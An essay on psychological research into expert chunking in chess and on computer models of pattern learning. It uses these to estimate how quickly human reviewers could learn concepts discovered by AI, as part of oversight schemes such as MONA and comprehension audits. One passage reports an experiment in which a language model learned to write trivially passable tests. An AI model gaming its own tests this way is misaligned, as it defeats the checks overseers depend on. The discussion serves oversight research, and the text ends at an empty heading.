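# Human Expertise, Chunking and the Time It Takes to Learn Concepts Discovered by AI

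## Why the speed of human learning matters for judging AI plans

Psychologists who study human expertise ask how people become very good at something, what experts know that beginners do not, and how long that knowledge takes to acquire. They began with chess players in the 1940s and went on to physicists, radiologists, programmers and others. Their findings now bear on a proposal for keeping powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems under control, which is to let a system act only on plans that human reviewers understand. An AI system may base a plan on an idea that no reviewer has learned. The reviewers must then reject the plan, learn the idea, or approve the plan without understanding it. Whether the proposal is practical depends a good deal on how long the learning takes.

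### The proposal and its cost

AI oversight already depends heavily on people, whose ratings and written principles shape how developers train models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link", because people must judge increasingly long and complex AI work under time pressure.

One response is to make AI plans easier to read. The engineer Eric Drexler described a way of organising AI work in which models carry out bounded tasks, with limits on time and money, and write their plans in a form people can interpret. That helps, but a person can read a whole plan and still not know the idea that makes it work.

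Another response is to train the system so that it never learns plans its overseers cannot follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. An action earns credit for everything that follows from it, including results many steps later, so the system can learn a long strategy whose purpose no human expert understands. Under MONA, an action earns credit for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later, but not for the actual later results. A strategy that makes no sense to the overseer therefore earns nothing extra.

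In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on the reward used in training but much higher on a separate set of good tests. MONA is a training method, not a rule for approving finished plans. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they thought were limited.

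They also acknowledge that a system limited to strategies people can understand will miss some incomprehensible ones that are very good. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, then came to see it as brilliant after the game. An overseer rating it beforehand would have given it a low score.

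Rejecting every AI plan that reviewers don't understand is safe but sometimes very wasteful. Trusting such a plan abandons the rule that reviewers should approve only what they understand, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. Teaching the reviewer keeps both the rule and the plan, but it takes time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists time among the things a reviewer needs, along with usable evidence, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, but it is referring to time to assess the evidence. When the idea is new, the reviewer also needs time to learn it, which may be far longer.

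### What chess research has to do with it

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. They took the task from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four.

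Chase and Simon's explanation was that chess masters see groups of pieces. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only a few items in mind at once, but each of their items is a familiar cluster of four or five pieces. A beginner sees two dozen separate pieces and reaches that limit almost immediately. Chase and Simon estimated the limit at about five items. *Chunks in expert memory*, a later experiment that used both a physical board and a computer display, found three or fewer in most cases.

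Chase and Simon also pointed out that masters examine better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. They traced this to the same store of groups, which lets a master take in the structure of a position at a glance. Masters built that store through what Chase and Simon called "years of constant practice".

If an AI system's plan combines ideas its reviewer knows well, the reviewer may be able to hold the plan in mind as a few chunks and have attention left to judge whether it is good. If the ideas are new, the reviewer has to work through the parts one by one and is likely to lose track of the beginning before reaching the end.

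The comparison is limited because it rests on only three players and because rebuilding a position is a different task from judging a plan. The years of practice also went into learning the whole store of patterns, so we can't infer from them how long someone who already has the rest would take to learn one more. That shorter time, which could be minutes or months, is what matters for a reviewer who is already an expert in the field.

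### Terms

A chunk is a group of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) defines a chunk by the strong ties among its elements and their weak ties to elements outside it. The letters I, B and M form one chunk for anyone who has heard of the company, as do the digits 1, 9, 3, 9 for anyone who thinks of the start of the Second World War. In chess, a castled king with the pawns in front of it is a typical chunk.

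Gobet and colleagues distinguish two ways of forming chunks that psychologists often treat as one. Deliberate chunking is conscious, as when someone invents a trick for remembering a phone number, and the person can easily explain the result. Automatic chunking happens without awareness as a person gains experience, and it is probably how chess players acquire most of what they know. Researchers have to infer these chunks from pauses or eye movements. An expert who has many of them may be unable to list them for a pupil, which is one reason expertise is slow to pass on.

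Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to now, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) gives its duration as roughly 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and its capacity as about four chunks, plus or minus one. For visual material, three or four is a reasonable estimate. Long-term memory holds everything older, such as a childhood address or how to ride a bicycle, and has no practical size limit. When a chunk comes to mind, short-term memory holds only a pointer to its contents in long-term memory. Finley calls the small size of working memory, a closely related term, the major bottleneck of human cognition. Learning lets each chunk carry more information but does not increase the number of chunks a person can hold at once.

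An expert performs a task, or works in a field, at a level that few others reach. *Expertise* (Bourne, Kole and Healy, 2014) includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the appraisers on the television programme *Antiques Roadshow* among its examples. Expertise is narrow, so an appraiser who can date a chair at a glance may know nothing about watches, and a leading mathematician may be a beginner at a technique that an AI system has just discovered.

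A concept is a unit of knowledge that can pass to another person or system and help them do a task. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give the example of a beak, since someone who knows what a beak is can use it to tell which animals are birds. They add that a concept should be minimal, with irrelevant information removed. A chunk, by contrast, is held in one person's memory, and learning a single concept may take one new chunk or many.

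Concept transfer means teaching people a concept that an AI system found, so that they can use it on new cases. Suppose software trained on photographs of tomato plants learns to detect an early sign of disease that gardeners have overlooked. The concept has transferred if a gardener who has studied some of those photographs can find the sign on plants in another garden. Schut and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters and concepts from the program AlphaZero.

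A reviewer is a person who must judge an AI system's plan or result before anyone acts on it, much as a building inspector checks the wiring before the electricity goes on.

Human uplift is the gain in people's own ability that comes from being taught by or about an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" more broadly, for any change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. A driver who reaches the right street by following satellite navigation has uplift in this broader sense. The driver's human uplift is whatever improvement remains with the device switched off, which may be none. Using AI can even reduce learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those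 who did not, with no significant gain in efficiency on average.

### The three quantities

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many new concepts a reviewer must learn, how long each one takes, and how fast AI systems produce more.

The number of concepts a reviewer must learn depends on what the reviewer has to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent, and places human decisions at defined points according to how risky and how reversible the action is. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) goes further for computer code. It proposes, as an opinion, that reviewers stop judging each change and instead judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, since these are short, stable and far fewer. This would reduce what reviewers must learn only where they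 can understand a decision without the ideas underneath it. A manager can approve a rule that customer data must stay encrypted without knowing how the cipher works, but may need that knowledge to choose between two ciphers.

Each concept's teaching time is the number of hours a learner needs to reach a stated level on new cases. Without a stated level, any figure can look short, and a learner tested only on the teaching examples may have memorised them.

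The pace of AI discovery is the hardest of the three to estimate, partly because the available figures measure how much code AI writes rather than how many new ideas it produces. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its content goes beyond what experts can understand. But thousands of lines of routine code may contain nothing that a competent programmer has to learn, while a short proof may contain an idea that nobody has met before. Teaching has to keep pace only with the rate at which AI systems come up with ideas that plans depend on and reviewers lack.

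A little arithmetic connects the three. Suppose a reviewer is B concepts behind, needs t hours for each and can study for H hours a week, while AI systems add r relevant concepts a week. The newcomers use up r × t hours, which leaves H − r × t hours for the backlog, so the reviewer catches up after

B × t / (H − r × t) weeks.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has ten concepts to learn, each takes eight hours, and the reviewer can study for 20 hours a week. If AI systems add one new concept a week, learning it leaves 12 hours for the 80-hour backlog, which the reviewer clears in a little under seven weeks. If they add two and a half concepts a week, the new concepts take up all 20 hours and the reviewer never catches up. This calculation leaves out forgetting, which adds hours, and the help that learning one concept may give with the next, which saves them. Several reviewers can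 also divide the work. Much of the disagreement over whether teaching must be too slow is about which values to use in this calculation.

### Three levels of learning

Learning a concept can mean at least three things: recognising a pattern, using it on new cases, and judging when it fails.

School physics teaches that an object's energy changes form while the total stays the same. Someone who recognises this pattern sees a block on a slope as an energy problem. Someone who can use it works out the speed of a roller coaster that wasn't in the textbook. Someone who can judge when it fails notices that friction is turning some of the motion into heat, so a calculation that ignores friction will be wrong.

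Students can know a procedure without knowing when to use it. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), an American review of research on learning, gives several examples. A student can pick the right formula for mass and energy from a list of three without knowing when to apply it. Students can solve every exercise at the end of a chapter and then do badly on a mixed examination, because the chapter had told them which formula to use. When asked how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on the ship, more than three-quarters of the children in one study gave a numerical answer. One fifth-grader added the numbers correctly to get 36 but didn't see that addition made no sense for this problem.

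The same gap shows up among much stronger students. In a comparison of historians and gifted high-school seniors, several seniors outscored several historians on a test of facts about the American Revolution. But the seniors were mostly stuck when given documents that contradicted one another, and the historians did far better, even those who specialized in Asia or the Middle Ages.

The National Research Council describes expert knowledge as "conditionalized", meaning that it includes the circumstances in which it is useful. It also stresses metacognition, the ability to notice that one's understanding is not good enough. In one study, a historian with no special knowledge of Abraham Lincoln read documents on Lincoln's view of slavery, and at first did no better than a group of trainee teachers. The trainees stayed with their first interpretation, but the historian saw that this first reading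 was inadequate, kept working, and finished about where a Lincoln specialist had begun. This was one person, but it suggests that general training in a field helps an expert find the limits of an unfamiliar idea.

A study that measures one level of learning does not measure the others. Rebuilding a chess position after seeing it for five seconds tests recognition, and choosing a good move in an unfamiliar position tests use. Neither shows whether the player could tell when the idea behind the move would lose the game, and most of a reviewer's work is answering questions like that. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a system follows a strategy nobody understands, it may have found something good that people missed or something bad that the scoring wrongly rewarded. Recognising the strategy is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

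The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose come closer to testing this. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to answer without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate answers examiners. If they could not explain the research, work on it would stop. The developers must understand the design and behaviour of their system thoroughly and be familiar with the main findings, but they need to know only as much as the industry in general about why the underlying model behaves as it does.

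The number of hours people take to learn to recognize an idea in an experiment is best read as a lower bound on the time a reviewer needs to learn it. A reviewer must also judge when the idea fails, which is hardly possible without first being able to recognize it.

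## Memory experiments with chess players

Chase and Simon's experiment is one of a long series in which psychologists used memory for chess positions to study chunks. The results show fairly clearly what strong players store, but they are less conclusive about whether a pattern learned in one place helps a person recognise the same idea in another, which matters for teaching.

### De Groot's recall task

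Adriaan de Groot published the first results in Dutch in 1946. In the procedure described in *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), he showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, and each player then rebuilt it from memory. The grandmaster in the study put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after seeing the position for only 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player barely reached 50%. Chase and Simon report that de Groot's masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and that scores dropped sharply below master level.

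Even de Groot's weakest player was a good club player, roughly Class A. Chess organisations measure playing strength with the Elo rating, on which Class A players fall between 1800 and 2000, experts between 2000 and 2200, and masters above 2200.

Even 50% is less impressive than it sounds, because De Groot later worked out that a player could get more than 44% right by ignoring the position and putting each piece where it usually stands in master games. He concluded that masters instead recognise particular formations, and he found that within seconds they could describe the main strategic features of a position and often see a reasonable move.

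### Finding where a chunk ends

De Groot wrote that masters see a position in "large complexes" but had no way to tell where one complex stopped and the next began. Chase and Simon designed their 1973 study to find these boundaries. They gave a master, a Class A player and a beginner 20 positions from real games and eight with the pieces shuffled at random.

In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position on an empty board and could glance at the original, on a board to one side, as often as necessary. In the recall task, a player who made mistakes looked at the position for another five seconds and started again. Chase and Simon filmed both tasks and timed each placement to a tenth of a second.

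Chase and Simon assumed that a player copying a position takes in one chunk per glance. When players put down pieces without looking back, the gap between pieces seldom exceeded two seconds. When they looked back, it averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of about two seconds as the boundary between chunks, and applied the same rule to the recall task, where players could not look back.

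To check whether the rule was arbitrary, they looked at every two pieces that a player placed in succession and noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces separated by a short pause tended to have several of these links, as neighbouring pawns that protect one another do, while those separated by a long pause had little more in common than two pieces picked at random. The links within a single glance also closely matched the links across short pauses in recall, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

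By this measure, the master's chunks in middle-game positions averaged 2.5 pieces, compared with 2.1 for the Class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. The gap was widest at the start of a reconstruction, when the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, all of which are common in chess.

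The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, compared with 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of items, the master should have recalled larger chunks but not more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger wholes, or fill gaps from general knowledge of such positions, but they left the question open.

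After the first look, the master added about four pieces with each further look, while the weaker players added five or six. This is relevant to teaching because it suggests that the master's advantage lay in what was already familiar, not in a better ability to absorb the rest. It doesn't show that the weaker players learned faster, since they had more pieces left to add.

### Shuffled boards

On the shuffled boards, all three players did worse at the first attempt than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. Masters' better memory is limited to chess positions that make sense.

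Masters still remember shuffled boards slightly better than weaker players do, although many textbooks say this advantage disappears. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, cite a pooled analysis of 13 studies in which the difference was small but statistically reliable. According to Gobet, masters place an average of 5.5 pieces correctly after seeing a shuffled board for five seconds, and players below Class B place 2.6. This is probably because shuffling sometimes leaves two or three pieces in a familiar arrangement by chance, and a player who knows more arrangements is more likely to spot it. Most single experiments tested too few players to detect the difference.

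This suggests that expertise helps people learn a new concept to the extent that the concept is made of familiar parts. A concept that an AI system discovers in chess or mathematics will probably be more familiar to an expert than a shuffled board, but it may be much less familiar than a normal position.

### Larger chunks on a computer screen

Chase and Simon's three players included only one master, who was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, gave both tasks to 26 players: five masters, nine experts and twelve Class A players. The players saw positions on a computer and placed the pieces one at a time with a mouse. Gobet and Simon subtracted the time spent moving the mouse to compare the pauses with those in Chase and Simon's 1973 study.

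The data supported the two-second boundary. When players copied a piece without looking back, they placed it within two seconds of the previous piece about 80% of the time, compared with about 1% when they had looked back. Gobet and Simon also tried a definition that ignored time, in which two successive pieces belonged to the same chunk if they shared at least two of the chess links. The two definitions agreed on 74% of placements when players recalled real positions.

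The chunks, however, were much larger than in 1973. In the recall task, a master's largest chunk in a position typically held about 17 of the 25 pieces, compared with five for the 1973 master. Gobet and Simon attributed much of the difference to how many pieces a player can hold. A person can grasp only about half a dozen chess pieces at once and has to pause to pick up more, so one large chunk may have looked like several small ones. The 1973 master may also have been out of form, since that player recalled 71.5% of the middle-game pieces and the new masters recalled 92%.

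The masters in the newer experiment recalled less than one chunk more than the Class A players, so the difference in number of chunks that had puzzled Chase and Simon largely disappeared. Strong players differ from weaker ones mainly in the size of their chunks.

It seems unlikely that anyone could learn a chunk of 17 pieces as a whole, because the exact arrangement would hardly ever come up again. Gobet and Simon explain chunks this large as templates, which have a fixed core and open slots that a player can fill in a fraction of a second. A master who recognises a familiar opening takes in perhaps a dozen pieces at once and then notes how this position differs.

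Templates may also explain why distraction does little harm to players' recall. Gobet reports that when the psychologist Charness made players wait 30 seconds and do another task before rebuilding a position, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. The wait was longer than short-term memory normally lasts, so some of the information must have reached long-term memory within seconds, which is possible if the player already has a template to store it in.

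Recall also depends on how a position is presented. Gobet and Simon describe a 1976 experiment in which Frey and Adesman built up a position over six slides, each shown for two seconds and adding a group of about four pieces. Players recalled more this way than when they saw the entire position for all 12 seconds. Dividing material into the groups an expert would see seems to help people take it in, although the experiment tested memory of the positions, not understanding of them.

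### How much extra time helps

In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon showed five masters, eight experts and seven Class A players real and shuffled chess positions for times ranging from 1 to 60 seconds. After seeing a real position for one second, masters recalled about as much of it as experts did after ten seconds, and only slightly less than Class A players did after 30.

Gobet and Simon fitted each group's results with the curve

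P = 100 − B × e^(−c(t − 1))

where P is the percentage of pieces that players recall after t seconds. The quantity 100 − B is what they recall after the first second, and c measures how quickly they pick up the rest. At every moment the player gains a fixed share of whatever is still missing, so the missing part halves every 0.69/c seconds. The table gives the fitted starting points and the halving times that follow from them.

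| Players | Real positions: recall after 1 second | Real positions: time to halve what is missing | Shuffled boards: recall after 1 second | Shuffled boards: time to halve what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 71% | 1.6 seconds | 19% | about 40 seconds |
| Experts | 34% | 9 seconds | 15% | about 1 minute |
| Class A | 25% | 21 seconds | 9% | about 2 minutes |

The curve fits the masters' scores only loosely, partly because they varied so much. After ten seconds with a real position, two masters scored about 85% and the other three more than 96%.

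Masters initially recall more pieces from real positions than Class A players do, and their recall improves more than ten times as fast with more viewing time. On shuffled boards, it improves only about three times as fast. Masters improve more slowly on shuffled boards than Class A players do on real positions, and after a full minute they still placed only about 17 of 26 shuffled pieces correctly.

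Gobet considers it unclear whether strong players use the extra seconds to learn new chunks or to recognise more old ones. If they are mostly recognising old ones, their speed on real positions is a poor guide to how fast they would learn something new. Their results on shuffled boards are probably a better guide, and their advantage there is much smaller.

### The same pattern in a different place

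Someone who learns an idea from one example needs to recognise it in others. How much extra teaching this takes depends on what a chunk contains.

Chase and Simon assumed that a chunk records particular pieces on particular squares. The psychologist Holding thought that chess players instead store general relations, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn protects, without recording the squares. The same chunk could then be used for White or Black and anywhere on the board, so a master would need perhaps 2,500 chunks, far fewer than the usual estimate of 50,000.

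A castled king shows the difference. White's king often stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black's king can have the same shelter at the other end of the board, and either king can castle queenside instead, which gives four versions of a similar formation. On Holding's view a player could store all four as one chunk, but if chunks include location, the player needs a separate chunk for each.

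In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) tested this with 25 players, who saw each position for five seconds. Some positions were normal, while others were flipped from left to right, from top to bottom (so that White and Black traded formations), or both ways. Flipping a board keeps every relation between the pieces and, with rare exceptions, leaves each side's chances unchanged. None of the players seems to have worked out how the positions had been changed.

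Flipping positions from left to right lowered recall by about ten percentage points, while flipping them from top to bottom made no reliable difference. With the left-right flip, masters dropped from 77% to 63%, experts from 50% to 39% and Class A players from 35% to 28%, so each group lost about a fifth of its normal recall. Gobet and Simon had expected the drop, because the flip produces positions that players seldom meet. After 20 moves, more than 80% of kings are on the king's side, and the flip moves them to the queen's side, where they appear in only about 8% of games.

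Gobet and Simon also cite experiments by Saariluoma, who swapped two quarters of the board. Players recalled the moved quarters even worse than shuffled pieces. But when Saariluoma assembled a board from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its proper place, players recalled it about as well as a real position. Familiar groups in familiar places were enough for good recall, even though the whole board made no sense as a game.

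If chunks are tied to location, a pupil has to learn one idea in many versions. This would increase the hours per concept in estimates of how long reviewers need to catch up. A grandmaster who learns a new way to attack a castled king may need to practise it separately against a king on the other wing. A mathematician might likewise learn a technique in one field and fail to see that it applies in another, although chess experiments can only suggest this.

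Gobet and Simon gave the same test to a version of CHREST, a computer model of chess memory, in which every chunk was tied to specific squares. Its score fell by about 11 points, nearly the same as the human players' scores, because many patterns also occur in flipped form in ordinary games. So the players' loss of only a fifth does not show that the other four-fifths of their knowledge is general. The experiment is good evidence against the extreme form of Holding's view, but it does not show how many versions of an idea a learner needs to study.

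Gobet and Simon accept that players may use both kinds of storage at once. They write that masters "surely possess some generalized chunks", such as the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. Recognising a general pattern takes longer because the player has to work out which piece fills each role. A specific pattern can also lead to a general response, so many different positions can prompt the same thought of attacking the king.

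Other experiments give Holding some support. Gobet describes work by Cooke and colleagues, who found that a general description of a position helped players more when it came before the position than after it. Holding also thought that players store much of their knowledge in words, but the evidence has gone against this. When Robbins and colleagues gave players a second task while they were looking at a position, a verbal task hardly affected recall, but a visual and spatial one cut it by more than two-thirds.

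These findings suggest that understanding a concept and recognising it at a glance are two separate things to teach. A verbal explanation may take only minutes, after which the learner can use the concept, but slowly. Learning to recognise it at a glance probably takes examples in many settings. A chess player short of time needs to recognise it quickly, but a reviewer with a week to examine an AI system's plan may not.

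### Does recall measure skill?

In a 1998 *Psychological Review* paper, Vicente and Wang called the recall task "contrived" because rebuilding positions from memory is not part of playing chess. They argued that the existing theories of expert memory could not explain why experts do well at such tasks, and proposed that experts recall more when the material contains relationships that matter to their goals and they attend to those relationships.

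Simon and Gobet replied that players learn patterns while studying games to find good moves, and that these patterns happen to help in the memory test. Vicente and Wang predicted that experts would have no advantage on a board that was random in every respect, including which pieces were on it. Gobet and Waters tested this with 36 players, from amateurs to grandmasters, and the stronger players still recalled more.

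Good recall does not necessarily indicate skill, though the reply explains why skilled players recall well. Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart. In that time the player's rating rose from about 1600, a middling club level, to a little over 2400, well above the threshold for a master. Recall hardly changed, because it was already close to perfect in the first test and was perfect in the second. The player's chunks did become larger and fewer, which Gobet takes as support for the chunking theory. Novices can also learn to recall positions through training.

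Vicente and Wang also complained that the chunking theory explains recall by familiarity and neglects meaning. Simon and Gobet point out that Chase and Simon defined chunks partly by attack and defence, which are central to chess. Chase and Simon also found some direct evidence that their master's chunks reflected meaning. They identified 18 strong attacks in the positions, and in 11 of them the master placed at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk. These pieces often stood far from the king they threatened, so their shared purpose tied them together.

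But the timing data alone can't show that chunks carry ideas. In the later replication, Gobet and Simon calculated which links between pieces predicted the length of the pauses within chunks. Colour, type and closeness mattered, while attack and defence added nothing significant. Gobet and Simon note that attack and defence links are relatively rare and that the other three also have meaning in chess. Even so, someone who knew nothing about the game could pick out neighbouring pieces of the same colour.

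Players' recall of a position also depends on what they do with it. Lane and Robertson had some players count the pieces on white and black squares, and others judge which side was better and choose a move. Those who judged the position recalled more of it. The difference disappeared when players knew in advance that they would have to rebuild the position.

Chess clearly involves more than pattern recognition. Simon and Gobet acknowledge that a program that chose its moves by recognising patterns, without looking ahead, played weakly. In 1982, Holding and Reynolds gave players of widely varying strength random positions to remember and analyse. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones, but they were better at searching for the best move. Gobet and Simon respond that a memory test on the starting position misses part of the process, because a player also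 recognises patterns in the positions imagined several moves ahead. That is plausible, since a few sensible moves can turn a strange position into a more familiar one.

On either interpretation, the stronger players reasoned better than the weaker players about the positions, even though they could remember them no better. Likewise, an expert reviewer may be able to judge some unfamiliar AI plans by working through their consequences, before learning to recognise the ideas in them.

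## Computer models of how chunks are learned

Memory experiments show what players have stored, but not how a chunk gets into memory or how long that takes. To study this, psychologists wrote computer programs that learn patterns from examples and have a short-term memory about as small as a person's. They gave each step of learning a duration in seconds so they could compare the programs with people. With these durations, a simple calculation can also estimate how long a master should take to learn all their patterns.

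### Sorting patterns through a network of tests

The oldest of these programs is EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which simulated how people learn verbal material. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote the first version in 1959, according to Lane and Gobet's *EPAM/CHREST Tutorial*. The chess programs MAPP and CHREST came later and learn in much the same way.

EPAM's long-term memory is a network of tests. Each test checks one feature of a pattern, and the result determines which test comes next. The path ends at a node, which holds a description of a pattern the program has processed before.

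A simplified program that has just started learning chess might see a white king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Its network is empty, so it creates a node for a king on g1. The next time it sees this group, the test for a king on g1 leads to that node, whose description contains only the king. The program then adds the pawn on f2 to the description, and on later encounters it adds the other two pawns. Psychologists call this adding of detail to an existing node familiarisation.

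Later the program encounters a castled king whose pawn has moved from g2 to g3. The tests lead to the same node, but its description no longer matches the board. The program adds a branch below that node, which tests for a pawn on g3 and leads to a new node. This step is called discrimination, and each new node is a new chunk. A small change in a familiar group can therefore require a player to learn another chunk, which is one reason the number of chunks gets so large.

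The table gives the times that the modellers assume for each step.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Carrying out one test in the network | 10 milliseconds |
| Placing a pointer to a chunk in short-term memory | 50 milliseconds |
| Filling a slot in a template | 250 milliseconds |
| Adding information to an existing chunk | about 2 seconds |
| Creating a new chunk | about 8 seconds |
| Building a template | from several minutes to hours |

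On these assumptions, recognising a pattern is dozens of times faster than learning one. If every test split the stored chunks in half, 17 tests would pick out one chunk among 100,000 in less than a fifth of a second. This is how an expert can know a huge number of patterns and still recognise one at a glance.

The 8-second figure comes from experiments in which people memorised verbal material, not from chess. Gobet and Simon elsewhere give a range of 5 to 10 seconds. The time needed to enrich a chunk is less certain, and versions of the model have used values from one to four seconds. Gobet (1998), in *Memory for the Meaningless*, describes the four-second value as arbitrary.

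### Where the 50,000 figure comes from

In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built MAPP by combining an EPAM network with an earlier program that imitated how chess players look at a board. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MAPP starts from a piece that stands out and sorts the cluster of pieces around it through the network. If it recognises the cluster, it puts a symbol for it in short-term memory and goes on to the next piece that stands out. It stops when it runs out of such pieces or holds seven symbols. To rebuild the position, it uses the network to turn each symbol back into pieces on squares.

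MAPP recalled more than Class A players but less than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these results to estimate that a program would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match the best players. Later writers usually give the single figure 50,000. Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent speaker of English knows about as many words.

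The range is wide because it comes from a long extrapolation. The extrapolation also assumed that short-term memory holds seven chunks, but later evidence points to three or four. A player who can hold fewer chunks needs larger ones to remember the same board, and any particular large group of pieces comes up less often than a small one. Gobet argues that if masters simply stored many such groups whole, the estimated number of chunks would have to rise a great deal. Templates are a way to avoid that increase.

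### CHREST and templates

CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures) extends MAPP. It simulates eye movements around the board, and each fixation covers the squares up to two away from the fixated one. It sorts the pieces on those squares through its network and places the chunks it recognises in a short-term memory that holds three. Newer chunks push out older ones, except that the largest chunk found so far stays until a larger one replaces it. CHREST learns by scanning several thousand positions from masters' games and adding or enriching chunks.

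In the version of CHREST that Gobet and Simon used in 2000, a chunk must contain at least five pieces to become a template. If more than three of the nodes that branch off below the chunk contain the same kind of information, such as a white rook, CHREST creates a slot for a white rook. A feature that recurs in different branches probably varies from game to game, so it makes sense to leave a space for it.

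One template that CHREST built this way has a core of 13 pieces, most of them pawns, and 13 slots. When Gobet and Simon showed the program a position of this type, it could fill five of the slots with a king, a rook, a bishop, a knight and a pawn. One item in short-term memory then stood for 18 pieces. Learning an arrangement of 18 pieces from scratch would take minutes, but filling five slots takes little more than a second.

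To test how much the templates matter, Gobet and Simon switched off access to the slots in their largest network. After ten seconds with a real position, the program placed 64.5% of the pieces correctly, compared with 84% with slots and an average of 92% for human masters. Its score without slots was hardly higher than after two seconds, because its short-term memory was full and it could store nothing more until it had time to learn.

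### Testing the estimate

Gobet and Simon built networks of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks to represent Class A players, experts and masters. They compared the networks' recall of real positions with that of the 20 players who had seen positions for 1 to 60 seconds. As before, the table gives recall after one second and the time needed to halve what is still missing.

| Group | Chunks in network | Recall after 1 second: players | Recall after 1 second: CHREST | Halving time: players | Halving time: CHREST |
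|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 500 | 25% | 30% | 21 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Experts | 10,000 | 34% | 44% | 9 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Masters | 300,000 | 71% | 55% | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The program reproduces the overall pattern, but its recall falls well short of masters' in the first second. Gobet and Simon chose the network sizes to match the players' recall after five seconds, so the real test is the fit at other durations. They acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks a master has. With 300,000 chunks, the program behaves roughly like a master, but a program with better templates might need fewer.

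Shuffled boards test plain chunks more cleanly, because templates rarely apply to them. Gobet used networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chunks on these boards. With room for four chunks in short-term memory, the networks recalled 10.5%, 15.6% and 20.3% of the pieces when they had ten seconds or less. Class A players, experts and masters recalled 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7%. Estimates for a master now range from tens of thousands to 300,000 chunks, and Lane and Gobet give 100,000 as typical for an expert in a complex field.

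The mirror-image experiment with players gave evidence against Holding's much lower estimate. This removes one reason to doubt the figure of 50,000 chunks, but it doesn't provide a separate count.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

In their 1996 simulations, Gobet and Simon let a simplified CHREST grow to 70,000 chunks and stopped at intervals to test it. Its recall closely followed the formula

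P = a + b × log N

where P is the percentage of pieces recalled, N is the number of chunks, and a and b are constants. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the scores, both for normal positions and for their mirror images.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time N is multiplied by ten, and in the shuffled-board results each tenfold increase in chunks added about five percentage points to recall. Going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 takes 9,000 new chunks, or 20 hours at 8 seconds each. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 new chunks, or 200 hours, but improves recall no more than the first step did.

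This is probably because some patterns are much more common than others. Castled kings turn up in most games, so the program learns them early and uses them often. Most of what it learns later appears in only a few positions.

Reviewers who want to be ready for any plan an AI system might produce face a curve like this, because each addition to their knowledge covers fewer cases than the last. But a reviewer who needs one particular idea does not have to wait for it to come up in ordinary experience, because a teacher can collect the rare examples and present them together.

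### Memorised opening moves

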